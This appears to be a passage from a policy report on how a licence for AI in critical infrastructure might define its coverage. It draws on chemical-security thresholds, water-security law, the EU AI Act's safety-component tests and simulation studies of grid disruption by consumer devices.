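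The form did create some work for tens of thousands of harmless sites. In 2007 commenters predicted hundreds of thousands of filings, or even millions, which they warned would overwhelm DHS. DHS had estimated 40,000, and by 2013 it had received information from roughly that many sites. The estimate might have been badly wrong if DHS had kept the "any amount" thresholds.

A more serious weakness is that the method misses sites that never file. In 2013 ammonium nitrate exploded at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killing 15 people. The business held far more than the reporting threshold but had not sent DHS a Top-Screen. An AI licence that began with a short filing would have the same problem with operators who didn't know about the duty or chose not to report their software, so the regulator would need other ways to find them, such as vendors' sales records.

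### Errors in the risk formula

DHS chose the high-risk sites with a formula, which for years contained simple mistakes and larger omissions. In February 2011 the contractors who ran the model for release hazards told DHS that it contained wrong data. When DHS corrected the model that June, about 250 sites that had faced duties meant for more dangerous places moved to a lower tier, and about 100 of them later left the programme.

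In October 2012 officials found that the model had left out population density for about 150 sites outside the continental United States, such as those in Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. DHS expected the correction to affect only about two sites, both of which already had a tier because of other chemicals.

GAO's larger complaint in 2013 was that the formula left out parts of what DHS's own regulation called for. The regulation listed three elements: the consequences of an attack, the threat (how likely someone is to try) and the vulnerability (how likely an attempt is to succeed). The formula counted deaths and injuries but not economic damage. It included no threat estimate for sites tiered because of theft, which were the great majority, and used five-year-old threat data for the others. It treated every site as equally vulnerable. DHS had asked owners about their guards and fences but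 decided not to use the answers, because it had not checked them and had noticed that owners tended to overstate or understate their weaknesses.

DHS did rely on owners for the distance a dangerous cloud could travel, which sites with toxic chemicals had to calculate. In 2015, eight years after the programme began, GAO reported that it had recalculated this distance for a random sample of 475 sites. It estimated that of the 36,800 sites that had filed, about 4,200 had got the distance wrong, with a margin of error from about 2,800 to 5,800.

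The corrections took several years. An outside panel from the Homeland Security Studies and Analysis Institute reviewed the formula in 2013 and made 44 recommendations. DHS then built a new method with help from experts in industry, universities and government. Sandia National Laboratories developed a model of economic damage and tested the revised method. From October 2016 DHS calculated the distances itself, and its staff checked nearly all filings by hand. By February 2018 they had sent back 1,956 filings, mostly for routine mistakes such as a wrong flammability rating. By May 2018 DHS had addressed or was addressing 39 of the 44 recommendations. The rest required formal changes to the regulation, partly because they concerned which chemicals it covered. In 2018 DHS was still using the chemical list it had published in 2007.

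The new formula changed the status of many sites. According to Chemical Facility Security News (2017), a specialist blog that reported a DHS presentation, DHS looked at a sample of 8,000 new filings and found that 51 percent changed tier, 35 percent stayed put, 5 percent entered the programme and 5 percent left it. The blog noted that the remaining 4 percent went unexplained. The percentages can't easily be shares of all 8,000, since 51 percent would be about 4,080 sites, more than the whole programme covered a year later. They may be shares of the sites that had a tier before or after the change. If so, the formula changed covered sites' tiers much more often than it changed whether a site was covered.

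The history suggests a risk formula needs outside auditors from the start. A utility that disagrees with its rating under the grid rules can usually add up the megawatts or the points and show where the mistake is. A chemical company could check its own quantities, but it was less likely to find an error in the government's model. Congress was still worried about this late in the programme's life. Industrial Cyber's *House Committee requests CISA for information on status and renewal of CFATS* describes a letter asking what the agency had done to make its tiering more transparent. A regulator that scored AI systems for danger would have even less experience to base its formula on than DHS had with chlorine.

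### Farms, universities and food plants

Many of the organisations that commented on the draft list in 2007 were dual-use operators with little connection to the chemical industry. Universities, medical laboratories and farmers asked for exemptions. DHS refused to exempt any industry on its own authority, reasoning that the danger comes from the chemical and its quantity, whatever the owner's business. Instead, it changed the thresholds and counting rules.

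Universities had argued that they keep small bottles of chemicals in hundreds of rooms, and that an attacker could do little with any one of them. DHS agreed about the risk of release. A site didn't have to count release chemicals used in a laboratory under a qualified supervisor, unless the work was in a pilot plant or was research outside the laboratory. The exclusion did not apply to theft, because a thief can collect small bottles. DHS also refused to exclude containers of a pound or less. It noted that some universities had admitted that their chemical inventories were incomplete or that they had none.

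A university could also choose whether to file for the whole campus or building by building. Suppose two buildings each hold 250 pounds of a bomb ingredient with a 400-pound threshold. A campus-wide filing would exceed the threshold at 500 pounds, but separate filings would put both buildings below it. DHS kept the power to decide what counted as a single facility, but it expected most owners to draw the boundary themselves. An AI rule with a threshold per site or per system would also raise the question of what counts as one site or system.

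DHS treated hospitals and medical research institutes the same way as universities, but made a smaller concession to food companies. A trade association asked DHS to exclude ammonia sealed inside refrigeration systems. DHS only raised the threshold from 7,500 to 10,000 pounds and told companies to count the ammonia in the pipes as well as in storage.

DHS set the theft threshold for ordinary ammonium nitrate fertiliser at 2,000 pounds, five times the usual figure for bomb ingredients. It wanted to cover manufacturers and distributors but not people who spread the fertiliser on fields. Even so, in December 2007, a month after publishing the final list, DHS wrote to farm groups giving them more time to file. The extension would last "until further notice", according to DHS's *Notice to Agricultural Facilities About Requirement To Complete Chemical Security Assessment Tool* (2008).

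The extension applied to sites that had to file solely because they used a chemical to treat crops, feed, land or livestock. Farms, golf courses, plant nurseries and public parks qualified, but chemical distributors and commercial spraying services did not. In 2010 DHS surveyed the whole supply chain to decide what to do next, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CFATS Agriculture Surveys Due Sept. 20* (2010). The extension was still in force in November 2019, when CISA published a fact sheet about it.

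That fact sheet, CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards and Agricultural Production Facilities*, shows how narrow the distinctions became once coverage depended on a chemical's purpose. A park did not have to report chemicals for its lawns, but it had to report chlorine for its swimming pool if it had enough of it. A fish hatchery could not use the extension because fish aren't livestock. A winery had to count the sulfur dioxide it used to clean equipment. In the terms used earlier for AI triggers, DHS had added an intended-use test to a rule about assets, so an inspector who found a drum of chemicals in a barn had to ask what the farmer planned to do with it.

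### The propane threshold

Almost 4,000 of the roughly 4,300 public comments on the draft list concerned propane. The draft threshold was 7,500 pounds, or 75 percent of EPA's figure for flammable gases. DHS gave typical tank sizes of about 2,205 and 4,418 pounds. A farmer with two of the larger tanks, used perhaps to heat a chicken house, would therefore have had to file. Propane dealers said even many of their residential customers would be affected.

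The dealers and their customers also disputed the danger. They calculated that an explosion of a 1,000-gallon tank would be felt out to about 500 feet, with enough pressure to break windows and cause injuries from glass but probably not to damage structures. They wanted DHS to adopt the fuel exemption that Congress had written into EPA's accident programme. DHS replied that Congress had not included one in the chemical-security law.

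DHS kept propane on the list but raised the threshold to 60,000 pounds, its estimate of the most that restaurants, farms and other non-industrial customers typically use. It also told sites to ignore any tank of 10,000 pounds or less. Three invented sites show how the two rules worked together.

- A poultry farm has 15 tanks of 4,418 pounds, or 66,270 pounds in all. None of the tanks counts, so the farm's total is zero and it doesn't have to file.
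- A dealer has two tanks of 40,000 pounds. Both count, and the total of 80,000 pounds means that the dealer must file.
- A factory has one tank of 50,000 pounds and five of 9,000, or 95,000 pounds in all. Only the large tank counts, so the factory doesn't have to file, although it has more propane than the dealer.

DHS justified the exclusion by saying that farmers' tanks are usually dispersed and far from towns, but the rule required neither. Five tanks in a row beside a housing estate were as exempt as five spread over a ranch. DHS could have written a rule about the distance between tanks, but a farmer can read the size of a tank much more easily than measure its surroundings, and DHS could still order an unusual site to file. DHS gave up some accuracy to spare thousands of households and small businesses a form that would almost certainly have led to nothing.

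That seems a reasonable tradeoff for propane, which people have stored for decades and whose explosions follow known physics. There is less experience with AI to show that many small installations are safe together.

### What the law exempted

DHS could adjust thresholds, but Congress set some of the exemptions. CFATS did not apply to public water systems, wastewater treatment works, ports and other sites under the maritime security law, sites owned or operated by the Defense or Energy Departments, or sites under nuclear regulation. These exemptions applied regardless of the chemicals present, so a waterworks with a full rail car of chlorine did not have to file, although a paper mill with 2,500 pounds did.

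In 2007 some commenters defended this result by saying that waterworks are not chemical facilities in the traditional sense and so pose a lower risk. That is a weak argument for a rule about releases, because chlorine escaping from a waterworks is as poisonous as chlorine escaping from a mill. A better argument is that another regulator already covers the site, but this holds only if that regulator's rules address the same danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023), GAO compared CFATS with eight other federal programmes in 2021 and found that the exemptions had left possible gaps. GAO also found that six of the programmes had some requirements that duplicated CFATS for certain sites.

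### What governs water instead

America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, the main federal law on drinking water security, applies to community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people. Each system must assess its risks from attacks and natural hazards, write an emergency plan, and review both every five years. The assessment must cover the utility's pipes, treatment works, chemicals, and "electronic, computer, or other automated systems". The smallest covered systems had until June 2026 to complete their second assessment.

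The coverage test is clear, but the law requires little of the utilities it covers. A utility certifies to EPA that it has done the assessment but keeps the document. EPA doesn't approve the assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the computers the assessment describes. Most of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems are too small to be covered, though they serve a small share of the population. The law places no equivalent duty on wastewater works, which were also exempt from CFATS.

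In March 2023 EPA tried to go further without a new law. States already inspect public water systems, including their equipment and operation, every few years in "sanitary surveys". EPA issued a memorandum stating that these surveys must also cover the cybersecurity of any operational technology the system uses. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and two national associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that EPA had exceeded its powers and had created a new legal duty without the public consultation that federal law requires. A federal appeals court suspended the memorandum in July 2023, and EPA withdrew it in October, before the court had decided whether it was lawful.

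DHS's letter to farmers had relaxed a rule for more than a decade, while EPA's memorandum, which tightened one, lasted seven months. Two cases prove little, but companies and states have more reason to sue over a new duty than over relief from an old one. If Congress wants water utilities to get a licence for AI, it would be safer to write that requirement into a statute than to have EPA rely on an existing one.

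Some in the industry would prefer a body like NERC. In April 2024, Representative Rick Crawford introduced a bill to create a Water Risk and Resilience Organization, which would write cybersecurity requirements, subject to EPA approval, for drinking-water and wastewater systems serving at least 3,300 people. The American Water Works Association, one of the groups that had fought EPA's memorandum, supports the idea. The bill expired when that Congress ended. Crawford reintroduced it in April 2025, and the new bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

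### What an AI licence for water could attach to

A law that required a licence for AI "in water systems" would therefore have no list of covered computers to refer to. The only widely used threshold is the number of people a utility serves, which regulators already collect. That threshold would determine which utilities had to apply for a licence, but not which of their software needed one.

A chemical threshold would be more specific, but the amount of a chemical that a plant stores is the wrong measure of the harm its software could do. Software that turns off pumps or adds too much of a chemical can harm customers even if the plant stores very little chlorine. A utility that switched from delivered chlorine gas to making disinfectant on site might drop below the threshold, even though the same AI would still control the dose.

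Congress could instead base licensing on the automated systems that each utility describes in its risk assessment. That would save work, but utilities write these descriptions for their own planning, and EPA doesn't normally see them. If listing a system meant it needed a licence, utilities would have the same reason to keep their lists short that electricity companies had before 2012.

The most promising option is to base coverage on what the software can do. A licence could cover any AI that can change a chemical dose, water pressure or the position of a valve without an operator confirming it. Legislators could not simply borrow the grid's 15-minute limit, because treated water may spend hours or days in tanks and pipes before anyone drinks it. A dosing error that nobody notices until the next morning would fall outside that limit but could still make people ill.

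Congress could combine this test with the CFATS approach. Every utility above a population threshold would file a short form listing the AI tools connected to its treatment and pumping controls and what each can change. The regulator would then require a licence for the few tools that could harm many people. The form would be quick for a utility that uses AI only in its office, and it would give the regulator a list of connected systems, which the water sector lacks. The threshold would still be hard to set. A threshold of 3,300 people would include many utilities with only a handful of staff, while one of 100,000 would leave out towns where a single faulty dosing system could affect the water at every tap.

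## When an AI system counts as part of critical infrastructure

A power company may use one AI model to run a turbine and another to answer questions about holiday pay. A law that required a licence for any AI "touching the grid" could cover both or only the first, depending on who interprets it. Legislators need a test based on what the software does and how quickly its mistakes affect the equipment.

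Suppose a company owns a power plant with four 400-megawatt units and buys a model that forecasts electricity demand and prices. At first, the finance department uses it to prepare the annual budget. Later, the model also recommends dispatch, meaning how much power each unit should produce, and an operator enters the figures. Finally, the company connects the model to the plant's controls and lets it issue the dispatch commands. A bad forecast can now do much more harm than it could when the model was used only for budgeting, even though the software has hardly changed.

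### Four roles for AI at a utility or plant

AI at such a company can control equipment directly, advise an operator, help with planning and forecasting, or do office work. In 2022 an AI system controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days, and the owner, now called ENEOS Materials, later adopted it for regular use. The Texas power company Vistra has used AI that recommends more efficient plant settings every 30 minutes to its operators. PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced in April 2025 that it would work with Google on AI tools for handling requests to connect new power plants. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, staff use generative AI to search technical documents.

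These cases show that each role exists but not how common it is. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and its partners published in December 2025, gives a rough idea of where each type of AI is used. It associates predictive machine-learning models mainly with operations and large language models mainly with business functions. If that is right, the AI closest to the valves and breakers is usually a predictive model rather than the kind used in chatbots.

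A mistake by an AI that controls equipment can affect that equipment directly, while a mistake in office work or long-range planning normally has to pass through several people first. An AI that gives advice is harder to classify, because its effect depends on what the operator does with the advice. A model that recommends dispatch every five minutes makes 288 recommendations a day. The operator is still making the decision if there is time to compare each recommendation with other information, but adds little except a few seconds of delay if they enter every one without looking.

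### What the EU treats as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on AI uses that it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't require a licence for AI in infrastructure. The high-risk uses include AI intended as a "safety component" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III, point 2). A component qualifies if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property.

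The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified both parts. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of functions such as efficiency, automation or user assistance is not a safety component. But an efficiency tool does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety.

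Two months earlier, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) had set out a narrower test for infrastructure. Under the draft, a system counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. It can do this by detecting danger, detecting a need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting harm, reducing the consequences, or supervising another safety system. The draft applies the test to these tools at electricity companies:

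| AI tool | High-risk? | Commission's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control that guard a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Detection of unusual data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
| Warnings of a coming outage, sent to the control centre | No | One precaution among several, and not essential |
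| Detection of unusual data for an operator to check | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
| Demand forecasts for running the grid efficiently | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to the potential harm |
| Monitoring of grid networks for cyberattacks | No | Solely for cybersecurity |
| Checking photographs of newly installed meters | No | No direct safety function |

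The second, third and fourth tools are hard to tell apart. All three report the condition of the grid, and a utility could easily buy one product that does all three jobs. The European Commission exempts the outage warning partly because a false alarm would not itself cause an outage. But an operator who relies on the tool may do nothing when it misses a real problem. The Commission counts both missed warnings and false alarms as failures in its separate chapter on AI in regulated products.

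It is also unclear whether a human operator's involvement affects how a system is classified. The European Commission states as a general principle that it has no effect on whether a system falls within an Annex III use, so a company can't escape the rules just by putting a person between the AI and the equipment. Yet one reason the Commission gives for exempting the outage warning system is that it doesn't act by itself.

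Backup systems can also affect whether an AI system counts. Finding worn parts is on the list of possible safety functions, but the Commission's example of a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines is exempt because the existing safety systems keep working independently. Under the American grid standards, having backup equipment doesn't exempt a device. The American rule therefore covers some computers whose failure would do no harm, while the European one relies on a backup that may fail at the same time as the AI system, especially if the same attacker can reach both.

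The draft's biggest weakness is its treatment of failure. In the products chapter, the European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Even though this AI is meant to save energy, it is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide. The infrastructure chapter, however, treats a system as a safety component only if it performs one of the protective functions. That is hard to reconcile with the amended Act, which applies the failure rule throughout the regulation. The guidelines are also non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

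### Cybersecurity tools and designated companies

AI used solely for cybersecurity is outside the infrastructure category, even if it guards a power company's most important network. The European Commission's examples include decoy systems that lure attackers and tools that detect stolen data. The exemption lets companies deploy a useful defence without first completing paperwork. But an intruder who fools the AI guarding a network may then reach the equipment behind it. The American standards exist to prevent that kind of attack, so they apply many of their requirements to the systems that control access to a protected network.

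Under the guidelines, a system is high-risk in this category only if an EU country has also identified the company using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. The EU test therefore depends partly on who uses the system, so the same AI pressure sensor may be high-risk at one water company and not at a neighbouring one.

A designated company doesn't have to tell a supplier about its status, so the supplier may not know which customers bring its product under the rules. The European Commission says that suppliers can build to the high-risk standard regardless, or that customers can require it in their contracts without explaining why. Confidentiality keeps a list of important targets from becoming public, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a particular system is covered.

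Nuclear power is mostly outside the category too. The Commission excludes safety components in nuclear energy production, which other laws cover. It may still include safety components in the electrical parts of a nuclear plant. A single large modern reactor can produce about 1,600 megawatts, as much as the whole plant in the example.

### Self-assessment and the exemption in Article 6(3)

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, decides whether the system is high-risk. It bases the decision on the system's intended purpose, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the sales material promotes them. Even so, the provider has a lot of influence over the result. Advertising a dispatch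 model as a way to protect turbines from damage gives it a safety function, but advertising only lower fuel bills does not, so cautious vendors might say less about safety.

Article 6(3) gives some systems another way out. A provider may exempt a system that falls within a listed use if the system does only one of four things:

- carries out a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
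- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for a later assessment

The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than the limited tasks it covers. A dispatch recommendation wouldn't qualify as preparation, since the European Commission treats a specific recommendation as playing a decisive part in the decision.

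Regulators learn less about AI systems that were never covered than about exempt ones. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must record its reasoning before supplying the system and register the system in an EU database. A provider that concludes its product isn't a safety component at all has neither duty under that article. If a vendor decides that its dispatch adviser is only an efficiency tool, the regulator may not learn of it until after an accident.

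If an infrastructure system is high-risk, the provider must manage its risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The provider normally checks its own compliance and signs a declaration, and it needs no prior permission from a regulator. National authorities can later examine a classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

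The duties for infrastructure and the other Annex III uses don't apply yet. The July amendments moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by then, on quality management. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before the new date stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private utility that installs a model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for years without having to follow the high-risk rules.

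### The forecasting model under the EU and grid tests

We can compare the two systems by imagining the 1,600-megawatt plant first in the United States and then in an EU country that has designated the plant's owner as a critical entity.

When the finance department uses the model for the budget, neither set of rules covers it. A bad forecast might leave the plant short of fuel months later, but the American test is whether a device's loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. The EU rules don't apply because a budget forecast has no safety function and no direct link to physical harm. The American result assumes that the company runs the model on its office network, outside the electronic security perimeter.

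The tests probably give different results once the model recommends dispatch. Suppose that, as demand rises, it wrongly recommends shutting down all four units, and the operator does so within ten minutes. The grid loses 1,600 megawatts within the 15-minute limit. If operators rely on the recommendations in real time, the better reading is that the model is covered, although a utility could argue that the operator caused the loss and the model only offered an opinion. NERC expected the 15-minute test to cover systems that operators use to monitor the grid, and those systems also do harm by misleading people. The model probably isn't covered if operators use its recommendations only to prepare the next day's plan.

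The EU draft takes the opposite approach. The European Commission's examples of exempt systems include an assistant that gives recommendations and predicts energy consumption. The Commission also exempts the imbalance forecasting tool because the link to harm is indirect, even though it accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead companies, affect the stability of the grid and disrupt the electricity supply. Under the American test, the same sequence of events would be a reason for coverage if it took less than 15 minutes.

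The model's status under American rules is much clearer once it issues commands. The grid standards cover it because its misuse could cut the plant's output within minutes. It gets a medium rating because it can affect all four units, whose combined capacity is above the 1,500-megawatt threshold. If the model ran in a control centre that operated this plant and others remotely, the rating would be high.

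Under the EU rules, whether the model counts as a safety component depends on what else protects the plant. Dispatch is meant to match output to demand at low cost, which is not a safety function. If a separate system would stop a turbine before a wrong command could hurt anyone, the Commission's approach suggests the model is exempt, even though the command might still remove 1,600 megawatts from the grid. If the model could override that protection, or if a wrong command could cause an explosion, the failure rule in the amended Act should make it a safety component.

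The middle case is a command that causes a blackout but no damage at the plant. A long blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating, and the Act cites large-scale danger to life as a reason for regulating infrastructure. The draft still separates harm to the infrastructure from a loss of service. The European Commission reasons, in discussing traffic software, that a system may affect the availability of a service without being responsible for harmful outcomes. That distinction seems too sharp for a power plant, since the main danger to the public from losing the plant is the loss of electricity.

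The American test also has a gap. Suppose the model can't send immediate commands but submits a schedule at 8 a.m. that another computer carries out at noon. A serious error in the schedule would take four hours to affect the grid. If the 15 minutes start when the model makes the error, the model may fall outside the definition, even though nobody checks its work. Legislators who borrowed the limit for AI would need to count the 15 minutes from when the equipment acts on the model's output.

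### Who is responsible when the use changes

The forecasting model became more dangerous because the power company found new uses for it. The European Commission explains that under EU law, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A utility that connected a budgeting tool to its controls could therefore have to produce the risk assessment and technical documents that a software company would normally prepare.

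The utility may not know how the model works well enough to do that. The European Union addressed this in the July amendments by requiring the original provider to hand over documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the new provider access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one, and many vendors will probably add that statement to their contracts. The rule gives a utility a good reason to ask before it connects anything, but a utility that goes ahead anyway may be fully responsible for a system it has little information about.

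Companies might also try to avoid the rules by dividing a product into modules. One could forecast demand, another could turn the forecast into a recommendation, and a third could send the command. The European Commission says that regulators should assess the modules as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it applies the same approach to AI agents that work through linked actions. The grid standards are less strict, and a plant owner who isolates the controls of each unit can get a lower rating. Legislators should reward real separation but not nominal division.

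### Wider categories in South Korea and Montana

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats AI as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in certain listed fields, including energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities. The law doesn't require the AI to be a safety component or the user to be a designated company. The category could therefore cover the forecasting model when it recommends dispatch, if a mistake could put people at serious risk. It would be difficult to apply the category to the model's use for the budget.

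A Korean company must review in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and may ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If the AI qualifies, the company needs measures such as a risk management plan, human supervision, and records of what the company has done. The company doesn't have to wait for approval, so this is not a licence. Asking the ministry is still useful, because a vague category is less of a burden when a company can get a clear answer before it spends money.

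The main purpose of Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is to limit government restrictions on computing, but it also sets a rule for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part. The company that deploys the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan written to meet federal requirements also counts.

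In the example, the word "controls" would exclude the budget and clearly include the commands. Whether it includes recommendations depends on how closely the operator checks them. The company may also write the policy after deployment, so Montana's law protects the public much less at the start than approval would. Still, the law is some evidence that people who dislike AI regulation in general may accept some of it for a power plant, which is the political assumption behind a narrow licence.

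### What the guidance asks operators to do

American operators can also consult CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries, including the NSA (2025) and the FBI, jointly published in December 2025. This voluntary guidance describes what a careful operator should do before and after connecting AI to equipment, but it offers no numerical threshold for deciding which systems matter.

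CDO Magazine's *CISA Unveils 4 Principles for the Secure Integration of AI* (2025) lists the guidance's four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI and train their staff. They should consider whether AI suits a particular job, including how it will use their data and the vendor's role. They should set up governance and keep testing the system. They should also build in safety and security, with human oversight and a plan for when the AI fails. The agencies strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions for operational technology.

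The forecasting example illustrates two of the risks that CISA names. One is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions move away from those in its training data. If a large data centre opened near the plant, a model trained on earlier years might underestimate demand every evening. Accountants could correct the error at the end of the quarter if the forecast were used only for budgeting, but if it controlled dispatch automatically, the grid could run short of power the same day. The other risk is that AI may bypass a safety process, for example if engineers let the model change a setting that used to need a second person's approval.

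Drift is a problem for any one-time approval. A model that a regulator tested in January may perform differently in July even if nobody has changed its code. A licence for AI in infrastructure would therefore need to require continued testing, and the guidance already explains reasonably well to operators what that involves.

### A test based on access and time

The easiest fact to check about the forecasting model is whether it has permission to change settings on the control network. An engineer can look this up in the network's configuration, and an inspector can repeat the check without knowing the model's design or the vendor's advertising. A licensing rule could cover any AI with that permission at a plant above a certain size, whether it sends commands immediately or schedules them for later. The rule should include efficiency tools, because a wrong command has the same effect whatever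 the tool is for.

Advice needs a second test, based on how long the operator has to check it. The rule might cover recommendations that operators normally have to act on within 15 minutes, unless they have a separate source of information good enough to reveal a serious mistake. The five-minute dispatch adviser would need a licence if operators had no such source, but a tool that suggested next week's maintenance would not. Water companies would need a longer limit.

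This would be less certain than checking network permissions, and a company could claim that its operators study every recommendation. The plant's records would help test that claim. The adviser makes 8,928 recommendations in a 31-day month. If operators accepted all of them, most within a few seconds, the regulator would have good reason to treat the model as if it controlled the plant.

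## Consumer devices that together affect the grid

A licence requirement based on access to a power plant's control network would not cover home thermostats, which have no connection to that network. But a company that sells smart thermostats can often command all of them at once. Each air conditioner they switch on may use only a kilowatt, but half a million use about 500 megawatts, roughly the output of one large generating unit. The promise to exempt consumer products is safe only if such devices can't do serious harm together.

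### Why sudden changes in demand matter

Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at each moment. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, the heavy spinning parts of the generators lose some of their energy and slow down. Their speed sets the frequency of the current, which falls below its normal level of 60 hertz in North America. If demand suddenly drops, the generators speed up and the frequency rises. A grid with more spinning mass, or inertia, changes frequency more slowly, which gives its controls more time to react.

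Automatic controls start adjusting the generators within seconds. If the frequency still moves too far, protective relays disconnect generators to prevent damage, which makes a shortage worse. Grid operators therefore keep reserves, and as a last resort automatic switches cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Under the Texas settings, the switches disconnect 5 percent of demand when the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, and a total of 25 percent by 58.3 hertz.

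### Two simulation studies that disagree

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulates what could happen if an attacker took control of many internet-connected appliances. It assumes that an air conditioner uses 1 kilowatt and a water heater uses 5.

The frequency simulations used a standard simplified model of the western American grid, with nine connection points and only 315 megawatts of demand. A sudden increase in demand of about 30 percent shut down every generator within ten seconds. Causing that increase would take about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters, but those numbers are low mainly because the model is so small.

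Researchers studied overloaded power lines using detailed models of the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. In the 2008 model, which had 21,000 megawatts of demand, a 1 percent increase in demand caused 263 line failures and cut off 86 percent of demand. An increase of that size would take about 210,000 air conditioners. The same percentage increase in the 2004 model caused one line failure and no outage, perhaps because fewer lines were already heavily loaded.

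Soltan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully modelled protections such as cutting off some customers early, so their cascades might be a worst case. Air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce. All the devices would also have to be within the same grid.

A year later, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added those protections. They simulated a real North American regional grid, which they had to keep anonymous, with more than 5,000 connection points and about 82,000 megawatts of demand. They assumed that the attacker could switch all the devices at once and that the devices were spread evenly across the grid.

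| Sudden change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent increase | 822,000 | Frequency fell to about 59.9 hertz, and no protection had to act |
| 10 percent increase | 8.2 million | Automatic switches cut off 5 percent of demand, and no lines failed |
| 30 percent increase | 24 million | Switches cut off 25 percent of demand, and parts of the grid ran at different frequencies |
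| 30 percent decrease | 24 million | Relays disconnected 25 percent of generation, and the frequency then recovered |

None of these cases ended in a complete blackout. Huang and colleagues also reran the nine-point model with 15 percent more demand. All the generators shut down when the model left out the automatic switches, but they kept running when it included them.

The Polish result surprised them. The Texas grid kept at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, while 1 percent of its peak demand was about 700 megawatts. They reasoned that if a 1 percent increase in demand could bring down the Polish model, the model probably didn't meet the usual standard of surviving the loss of any one component. The earlier study also removed lines as soon as they were overloaded, whereas real relays allow some time before disconnecting them.

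The 2019 study is the better guide to a large, well-run grid. Its results still give some cause for concern, because 5 percent of demand on that grid is about 4,100 megawatts, and losing it would mean a blackout for the customers affected. The study also assumed that every protection worked as intended, and it left attacks concentrated in one area for later research.

In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah questioned whether existing protections are enough against a well-informed attacker. They used electric-vehicle chargers as an example of a high-wattage device. Cardenas had also worked on the reassuring 2019 study.

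Home batteries could cause larger swings per device. One that switches from charging at 5 kilowatts to supplying 5 kilowatts changes the demand on the grid by 10 kilowatts. Sudden changes can also happen without an attacker. If one AI model manages charging in a million homes and starts charging every battery the moment the price drops, the effect on the grid's frequency is the same as if an attacker had started them all.

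### When Virginia's data centres disconnected

The best evidence that uncovered equipment can affect the grid comes from data centres. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed. The line's automatic controls tried several times to restore it, causing six short drops in voltage within 82 seconds. The grid's protection worked properly each time, but about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, disappeared, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres at 60.

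The data centres had switched to backup power to protect their computers. Many had controls that counted voltage drops and, typically after three within a minute, kept the site on backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the same moment and stayed off for hours.

The event did little harm. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes, though operators had to lower the voltage. But 1,500 megawatts is also the threshold at which power plants get a medium rating, and the grid security standards did not cover the data centres.

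A second loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia triggered a loss of about 3,800 megawatts. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes this loss as the largest PJM has experienced. According to PJM, the voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, which caused others to disconnect. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, and the grid's reliability was not significantly harmed.

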